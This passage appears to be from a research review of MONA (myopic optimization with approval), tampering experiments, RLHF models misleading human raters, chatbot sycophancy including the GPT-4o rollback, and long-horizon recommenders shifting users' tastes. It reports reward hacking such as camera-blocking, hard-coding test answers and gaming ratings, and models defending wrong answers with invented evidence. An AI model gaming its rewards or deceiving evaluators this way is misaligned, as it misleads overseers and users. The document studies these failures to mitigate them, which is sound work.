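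A longer horizon doesn't always produce a higher return. Farquhar and colleagues construct a small decision problem in which an agent looking one step ahead earns 91 in total and an agent looking two steps ahead earns −91. When $M>1$, rewards beyond the present step's horizon can also affect it indirectly, because they affect how the agent learns to act at its next steps, and those actions affect the rewards that the present step does count. The researchers expect this effect to be milder than that of ordinary long-horizon training, but they can't predict it exactly.

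They obtained the horizon results with value iteration, which calculates the best action in every position. They also trained neural networks with PPO and averaged the results over ten trials. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* summarizes the released data, in which ordinary PPO ended with hacking in 91.5% of cases and the intended behavior in 7.7%, while MONA ended with no hacking and the intended behavior in 99.9%.

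A myopic agent might avoid a hack only because it never tries the hack. To test this, Farquhar and colleagues started MONA training from a policy that always blocked the camera. The agent stopped blocking the camera after about as many training steps as it took to learn the task from scratch. They plot the best of three trials and report that the others looked similar. Since this agent used the hack from the start, the result is good evidence that MONA changes what training reinforces, rather than only limiting what the agent explores.

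### When approval depends on results

A natural way to produce approval is to let someone finish the task and see how well it goes. Farquhar and colleagues warn that this can bring the hacks back. They list six ways to produce approval, in roughly decreasing order of safety.

| How the overseer judges a step | What the agent can gain from |
|---|---|
| Predicts whether it would help the overseer complete the task | Steps that fit the overseer's own plan |
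| Predicts whether it will help the agent complete the task | Steps that look useful to the overseer |
| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | Steps expected to score well, including hacks that the predictor doesn't report |
| Completes the task from that point and uses the score | Nudging the overseer into completing a hack unknowingly |
| Has the agent complete the task in a simulator | Any hack that works in the simulator |
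| Has the agent complete the task for real | Any hack, as in ordinary training |

The main experiments used the second method. To test something like the fourth, the researchers returned to the loan task and had a frozen model decide based on each rewritten application. They used the score for that decision as the approval for the rewriting step. Changing the applicants' nationality now changed the agents' decisions, even though training was still myopic.

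Theorem 3.1 doesn't cover this version because the theorem's diagram has no path from the action through later events to the approval. The frozen model adds such a path, in which the action affects the rewritten text, the text affects the frozen model's decision, and the decision determines the approval. The agent can influence its approval without planning for its own next step if the overseer's procedure includes a next step that the agent can affect.

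The paper's other theorems show how closely MONA can approach ordinary training. If the approval equals the reward that some expert policy would go on to earn, a MONA agent earns at least as much as the expert, because it makes the best choice at each step assuming the expert takes over afterwards. If the approval comes from the policy with the highest possible reward, MONA learns a policy that earns just as much. Farquhar and colleagues call such approval "ideal", but in the gridworld, where the measured reward favors pushing in two boxes, an agent trained with it would learn to block the camera. MONA was safe there because the approval came from a policy that pushed in only one box.

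A company could produce the same effect by repeatedly recalculating the approval from the results of its latest agent. Each round would improve on the previous policy's measured reward and move towards the long-horizon result, as with the video site that keeps retraining on session length.

### Tampering that pays at once

MONA can't prevent hacks that need only one step. In the programming task, an agent could write a program that recognizes each test input and returns the expected answer without solving the problem. The flattery that chatbots learned to use in single replies is also a one-step hack.

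Training over several steps can also produce these one-step hacks. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) compares training on single replies with training on whole conversations, where the reward is the average score of the replies. In both cases, the reward model's scores kept rising while performance on a separate evaluation improved and then declined. Both kinds of training produced some of the same tricks, such as asking several questions at once.

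An older experiment directly measured tampering by myopic agents. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) trained agents to collect apples in a 3D world. The distance between two movable blocks stored an agent's feedback, so the agent could change it by pushing or carrying a block. They counted an episode as tampering if the stored feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

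The myopic agents learned from approval with $\gamma=0$. The approval came from a network that had learned each action's long-run value from true rewards and did not account for tampering. Some agents used Q-learning, and others used a policy-gradient method, which adjusts action probabilities directly.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Long-horizon, reward read from the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
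| Myopic approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Myopic approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Long-horizon, true reward that it can't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The last agent gains nothing by moving the blocks, so its 6% is a rough measure of accidental disturbance. The myopic agents tampered more than that, but far less than the long-horizon agent that read its reward from the blocks. Uesato and colleagues found that the myopic agents tampered only when they came across a block on the way to the apples. This matches the theory of myopia, which predicts that such agents will use existing opportunities to tamper but won't go out of their way to create new ones.

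The drop from 78% to 26% or 18% can't be attributed to the horizon alone, because the kind of feedback also changed. The long-horizon agent learned from rewards, while the myopic agents were helped by approval based on a network that had already learned the task. The long-horizon agent's results also varied more, by 20 points across three seeds, compared with less than 3 points across two seeds for the myopic agents. MONA's language-model tasks better isolate the effect of the horizon.

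In a second apple-collecting task, the myopic agents all tampered in 1% to 3% of episodes, compared with 68% for the ordinary agent. The approval came from a network that the researchers had trained to avoid tampering. They attribute the low rates to that network, which makes this task weaker evidence that myopia itself reduces tampering.

Decoupled approval addresses tampering that pays immediately. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one of them, $a$, and asks for approval of the other, $k$. Training then changes the probability of $k$. Let $\delta(s,k)$ be the true approval and $c_{s'}$ the error that tampering adds in the next state. The agent receives

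$$\delta(s,k)+c_{s'}.$$

If $k$ and $a$ are the same action, as in ordinary approval training, an action that increases $c_{s'}$ gets credit for the increase. If the agent draws them independently, the error depends on $a$ but the credit goes to $k$. Every possible $k$ receives the same error on average, so the error gives none of them an advantage. For the policy-gradient method, the expected contribution of the error is

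$$\mathbb{E}[c_{s'}]\;\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)\right]=0,$$

because the second factor is always zero.

In a two-action test, the honest action has a true approval of 1, while the tampering action has a true approval of 0 but adds 10 to the feedback. Ordinary myopic training therefore favors tampering even with $\gamma=0$, because tampering receives feedback of 10 and honesty receives 1. In 100 runs of Q-learning with myopic approval, the agent never learned to favor the honest action consistently. With decoupling, it did so in 98 runs.

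The decoupled Q-learner also needs a correction for how often it requests feedback on each action. Without it, the honest action won consistently in only 15 of the 100 runs. When the policy favors tampering, the agent tampers more often and requests feedback on tampering more often, so it associates tampering with high feedback. Krueger and colleagues' Q-learners cooperated for a similar reason.

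The guarantee holds only if tampering adds the same amount to the feedback about every action, which limits what decoupling could do about preference manipulation. Uesato and colleagues introduce their problem with a personal assistant that makes its user easier to satisfy, for example by getting her into the habit of giving high ratings. The assumption would hold for a user who rates everything one point higher, but not for a reader who develops a taste for crime stories, because her ratings would rise for crime stories and not for gardening. The researchers tested neither case.

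### How large a step should be

Since MONA protects only against hacks that span several steps, its safety depends on how actions are divided into steps. Farquhar and colleagues recommend steps small enough that the overseer can evaluate each one accurately and that none can contain an unacceptably dangerous action. But steps can also be too small, because an overseer may have little to say about a single click. A commenter on the post *MONA managed myopia with approval feedback*, who thinks the method workable, suggests grouping perhaps 100 such actions into one step. That would make approval easier to give, but the policy could then be rewarded for an entire 100-click plan within one nominally myopic step.

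Judging every step well is difficult even when the agent has no plan to deceive. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) describes a video-editing agent that was rewarded for its final result and for the quality of each turn, which a judge scored. After 30 training updates, the turn scores kept rising while the reward for the final result fell. The agent continued to gather evidence and often stopped before committing to an answer. Phasing out the turn scores between updates 20 and 30 reduced the problem.

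That experiment didn't test MONA, since its agents also learned from outcomes, but its remedy is the opposite of MONA's. Relying on the final result makes sense when the result is hard to fake. MONA is meant for cases where the result can be faked more easily, so it has to rely more on the overseer's judgement of each step. In 2025 Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time and preferred better monitoring, because people could still detect and correct most reward hacking.

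### Attempts to extend the result

Little follow-up work has been published. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Nathan Heath reran the value-iteration version of the gridworld, but his hacking rates for PPO come from the original researchers' released data. These rates confirm that the data match the published claim, but Heath did not independently replicate the PPO training.

Hacking did not return in Heath's pilot with a learned overseer, which consisted of two simple classifiers. One predicted whether an action would lead to the intended behavior, the other whether it would lead to hacking, and the approval was the difference between their outputs. His best run, with a horizon of 1, completed the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. It lasted 1,536 steps, or about 31 episodes if each ran to the 50-step limit, while the original PPO runs lasted around a million steps. Heath used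 mostly single seeds and says the classifiers may have been too weak to teach the agent anything, including how to hack.

Farquhar and colleagues also report a failed experiment. Two language-model agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and each could afford the higher price in half of them. The researchers expected ordinary training, which counted the whole series, to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices. They expected MONA, which counted one auction at a time, to leave the agents competing. Both methods ended in competition. The ordinary agents sometimes tried to coordinate and earned more when they did, but the behavior never became stable. The researchers blame the learning set-up, which had longer episodes and two agents changing at once. Since the ordinary agents didn't learn to take turns reliably, the experiment provides little evidence about whether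 myopia would have prevented it.

As of October 2026, no published test of MONA appears to use a language model larger than Gemini 1.5 Flash. Both successful language-model tasks have only two steps, so all the evidence about longer plans comes from the gridworld. A stronger model might find multi-step hacks that Gemini 1.5 Flash could not, which would make the comparison with MONA more informative. It might also find better ways to win approval in a single step, which MONA does not protect against.

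## Evidence from real people and deployed systems

The MONA experiments had no users, and most of the recommender and chatbot studies used simulated ones. Companies have compared myopic and long-horizon recommenders on real users, but they wanted to know which policy gets more engagement, so their published results provide little evidence of what happened to people's tastes.

### Live tests of long-horizon recommenders

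The best-matched comparison comes from YouTube, where Jain and colleagues tested their SlateQ method on the homepage for three weeks with a small fraction of users. The existing system ranked videos partly by the immediate engagement it predicted for each one. The researchers replaced that prediction with an estimate of cumulative engagement over the following days, and kept the network design, the inputs and the other parts of the score the same.

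Visits to a homepage can be minutes or weeks apart, so the system discounted by time instead of by step. Relative to a reward at time $t_1$, a reward at a later visit $t_2$ had the weight

$$\gamma^{(t_2-t_1)/c},$$

where $c$ sets the time scale. With $\gamma=0.9$ and $c$ equal to one day, for example, engagement a week later would count for 48% as much as engagement now. Jain and colleagues don't give the values they used, or the number of days after which they cut off each user's history, so readers can't tell how far ahead the policy looked.

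Users in the long-horizon group were engaged for longer per session throughout the test. The longer horizon probably caused this, since little else differed. But the policy could have increased engagement by finding better videos, avoiding videos that disappoint people, or moving people towards material that holds their attention longer.

A simulation in the same paper shows how these explanations can apply together. Policies with $\gamma=1$ earned up to 9.7% more engagement than random recommendations, compared with 4.5% for policies with $\gamma=0$, and they recommended higher-quality documents. The simulated users' interests shifted as they read, and Jain and colleagues describe nudging those interests towards higher-quality topics as part of the long-term trade-off. They report engagement and quality, but not how far interests moved. They also had no independent measure of quality on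 the real site.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) tabulates five live comparisons from YouTube's policy-gradient experiments, which Chen and colleagues published in 2019. None of the five varied the horizon, so they can't confirm the account by Carroll and colleagues that longer horizons helped YouTube avoid clickbait. The largest gain, 0.85% more viewing time, came from correcting for the fact that the system recommends several videos at once. The same change slightly reduced the number of videos people watched.

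*RecoMind* (2025) reports a much larger test on a video platform with 40 million users, comparing a policy trained for rewards over a whole session with a greedy one-step policy. The session-level policy increased the number of videos watched by 8.85% and the number of "long watches" by 15.81%. The share of viewings that counted as long therefore rose by about 6%, which is some evidence against a simple clickbait strategy. However, a long watch needs to last only ten seconds. *RecoMind* presents these results as greater engagement and satisfaction, but the figures don't measure whether people were glad they had watched the videos.

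Some long-term recommenders aim to change people's behaviour. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) describes earlier work at Spotify based on the hypothesis that recommendations improve long-term satisfaction by helping listeners form recurring habits with particular pieces of content. One model predicts whether a listener will briefly engage with an item, and another predicts how strong her later habit will be. A forecast of how often she returns doesn't show whether she is grateful for the habit or wishes she could drop it.

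Large platforms can ask users directly whether they are satisfied. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) reports a seven-day test on a short-video platform, where engineers added questionnaire answers to the training of an existing recommender. Satisfied answers became more common, dissatisfied ones became rarer, and people watched for longer. The test changed the reward but not the horizon, and it used questionnaires both to train the new system and to judge it. Even an independent questionnaire would miss some preference shifts, because a person whose tastes have shifted to fit her feed should be satisfied with it.

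### A "short-horizon" method that looks far ahead

Long-horizon training needs a lot of data, and Mazoure, Mineiro and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Long-Term Metrics in Recommendation Systems using Short-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, tried to get its benefits more cheaply. Their method, SHPI, plans over $k$ steps, roughly the length of one visit, and then adds a bonus for the state in which the visit leaves the user:

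$$\sum_{m=0}^{k-1}\gamma^m r_{t+m}+\gamma^kV^{\mu}(x_{t+k}).$$

Here $x_{t+k}$ is the user's state after those steps, and $V^{\mu}$ is an estimate, learned from logs, of the reward the existing recommender $\mu$ would earn from that state onward.

SHPI keeps long-term incentives despite its name. Mazoure and colleagues note that if the bonus equalled the best achievable future reward, even a one-step learner would find the optimal long-horizon policy. The bonus therefore rewards even a nominally one-step recommender for the results of changes in users' tastes. MONA also finds the optimal long-horizon policy when its approval comes from the policy with the highest possible reward.

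Mazoure and colleagues tested SHPI on an artificial recommendation problem, a shopping simulator called RecoGym, a simulator of HIV treatment and a private dataset. Only the private dataset contained real logs, which recorded 120,000 interactions by 10,000 users of a live recommender over three weeks. The long-term reward was the likelihood that a user would renew a subscription. They used these logs to fit a model of the users and tested the policies inside that model, so SHPI never made a recommendation to a real person.

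| Policy | Long-term reward in RecoGym | Long-term reward in the model fitted to real logs |
|---|---|---|
| Policy that generated the training data | −0.13 | −0.69 |
| Contextual bandit, which looks one step ahead | −0.02 | −1.53 |
| One-step neural network trained on reweighted logs | 0.25 | −0.98 |
| Standard offline reinforcement learning | 0.08 | −1.02 |
| SHPI | 0.33 | −0.29 |

In the model fitted to real logs, SHPI was the only method that improved on the policy that generated the data. In RecoGym, its lead over the one-step network was only 0.08, smaller than the reported uncertainty of about 0.15 for each method. The one-step network didn't plan, but it was trained on the long-term reward. When all the methods were trained on clicks instead, none earned a long-term reward above 0.11. As in the shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues, the choice of reward mattered a great deal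 even without planning.

Standard reinforcement learning did poorly because its estimates of distant rewards were unreliable. On the artificial problem, with logs from a good but noisy policy, full-horizon estimates led to an average return of 1,499 ± 8,005, compared with 8,411 ± 32 for SHPI's $k$-step estimates.

SHPI's results don't measure preference shift, because the method assumes that each user's preferences stay the same. The HIV task doesn't involve preferences at all. Mazoure and colleagues leave live deployment and changing preferences to future work.

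### People who rate chatbots

Most chatbots learn from feedback on single replies, and experiments with real people confirm that such training can produce feedback gaming. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's chatbot partly on the predicted chance that a user would give a reply a heart. The prediction could use up to ten turns of conversation, but each reward was for a single reply, so the policy was myopic.

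Users were randomly assigned to three versions of the chatbot that differed only in the weight given to hearts in training. Compared with the version trained without hearts, a weight of 0.1 raised the rate of hearts by 9.7%, and a weight of 0.3 raised it by 28%. Users gave hearts to only about 0.1% of messages, so even the larger increase is roughly three more hearts per 10,000 messages.

Under strong optimization, the chatbot began adding repetitive endings such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Users often give a heart when they close a conversation warmly, and the policy had apparently learned to imitate those endings. The heavier weight on hearts also lowered the chatbot's helpfulness and safety scores. This gaming was much milder than what Williams and colleagues found with simulated users, but Han and colleagues also trained with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety.

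In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes a model's wrong answers harder to recognize. RLHF usually rewards a model using a cheaper stand-in for human judgement. They recruited 35 people to judge answers about long texts and 10 computing students to judge programs. Each group assessed outputs for 250 questions, with three minutes per answer or ten per program. The participants didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

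| Task and source of the training reward | Increase in approval (percentage points) | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs judged correct, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, model of earlier human judgements | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, model of public votes on chatbots | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

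Approval rose although the models barely became more accurate. After training, the models defended wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence, and their wrong programs often passed the tests that the students wrote. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase can't come from the model getting different questions wrong. The training did not use ratings from these 45 people, so the models had learned to exploit stand-ins for human raters, and the effect carried over to new raters.

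Chandna, Fluri and Carroll challenge this result in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*. They reviewed the code and concluded that major bugs made the training unrealistic and highly prone to reward hacking. When they corrected the problems in one experiment, they found no evidence for the original claims. They don't dispute that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and Carroll also worked on the study that found this behaviour with simulated users. The people in the original experiment did make more mistakes, but the size of the increase is a poor guide to what properly implemented training would do.

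### The GPT-4o rollback

A similar problem reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after completing the release.

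The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI initially assessed that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company describes its training as rating responses to a prompt and making highly rated ones more likely. The case looks like single-step feedback gaming, although several things changed at once and OpenAI published no experiment that isolates the cause.

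OpenAI had tested the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and released the update because of the positive results. An experiment that compared myopic and long-horizon policies using only ratings and usage could also wrongly favor the more sycophantic policy.

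In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the problem, OpenAI attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback and said it would give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. If this means using a policy that plans ahead, it conflicts with the idea that myopia protects users, but there is no conflict if OpenAI only collects its feedback later. The account doesn't specify which it meant.

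In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report for the evaluation organization METR, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that agents in a July 2026 hacking incident seemed driven mainly by learning how their scorer worked. The investigation did not compare them with a myopic agent.

### The missing field experiment

The evidence from real users separates into tests that varied the horizon and tests that asked people what they thought.

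| Source | Did the horizon vary? | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues, live test | Yes | Engagement time |
| Chen and colleagues | No | Viewing time and videos viewed |
| *RecoMind* | Yes | Videos watched, long watches and saves |
| *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* | No | Reported satisfaction and engagement |
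| Mazoure and colleagues, private dataset | Yes, but only in a fitted model | Predicted subscription renewal |
| Han and colleagues | No | Heart reactions |
| Wen and colleagues | No | Approval and errors of judgement |
| OpenAI | No | Ratings, side-by-side choices and usage |

None of these results compares people's preferences before and after they use a recommender. A direct test would randomly assign users to recommenders that differ only in $\gamma$, including at least one intermediate value, because some kinds of influence may increase reward only at intermediate horizons. Another group would see mostly random recommendations, to estimate how much preferences change anyway. Each policy would be retrained only on its own group's data, since a click predictor trained on a manipulative policy's logs can learn to copy that policy.

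Clicks alone can't measure the shift, because each group would be choosing from a different feed. The experimenters could show every group the same selection of articles at the start and at the end, and compare what people choose. They could also survey people about their interests at both points and again some months after the experiment. If they also asked people at the start how they would like their interests to develop, they could judge the result partly by people's original preferences, rather than only by their changed ones.

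Such an experiment would need many people, but the number is feasible. Suppose the two groups differ by 2% of a standard deviation on some scale of taste. Detecting that difference 80% of the time, at the usual 5% significance level, takes about 39,000 people per group, or about 20,000 if answers before and after correlate at 0.7. If one user in twenty completes both surveys, the company must invite 400,000 per group to get those 20,000. For comparison, the test in *RecoMind* had 40 million users.

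It is less clear how long the experiment should last. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (2025), by the team that runs the research news recommender POPROX, notes that little or no published work follows users' experience over time or examines how long an effect takes to appear and how long it lasts. POPROX has regular readers and surveys them with single questions from established scales, so it could host a small version of the experiment. Some people will leave during a long study, so the experimenters would have to separate changes in people's tastes from changes in who remains.

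The long-horizon policy also has to be capable enough to manipulate users' preferences. A company would probably start training it on logs from an older recommender, and must then correct for differences between the two policies' choices. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) describes the standard correction, which multiplies together one probability ratio for every step. If the new policy is 1.2 times as likely as the old one to make each of 20 recommendations, that history gets a weight of 38, so a few unusual histories can dominate training. The paper tests keeping only some of the ratios to limit this noise. Han and colleagues also warn that very long-term signals, such as whether users stay, can be hard to model. If the long-horizon group didn't produce more engagement over the whole trial than the myopic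 group, finding no extra preference shift would be weak evidence against manipulation by long-horizon policies.

The experiment raises an ethical problem because it deliberately exposes people to a policy that might manipulate them. Participants must give informed consent, but people who know that their feed may change their tastes may resist it, which would make the effect look smaller. Experimenters could describe the general purpose without revealing who gets which policy, let people leave at any time, and stop if a group's answers move beyond a limit set in advance. They could also begin with music or hobbies, where mistakes would do less harm than in politics or health, though finding no effect for music would be weak evidence about political news.

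The objection has less force when a company already plans to test a long-horizon recommender for commercial reasons. Its users will be exposed to both policies anyway, and the company could add surveys to find out whether the exposure changed them. It may still have little incentive to run the surveys, because finding a large shift would be embarrassing and finding a small one wouldn't raise revenue. Outside researchers have more reason to run them but rarely control a recommender with enough users, so they would need a company to cooperate and to agree before the trial that they can publish whatever they find.
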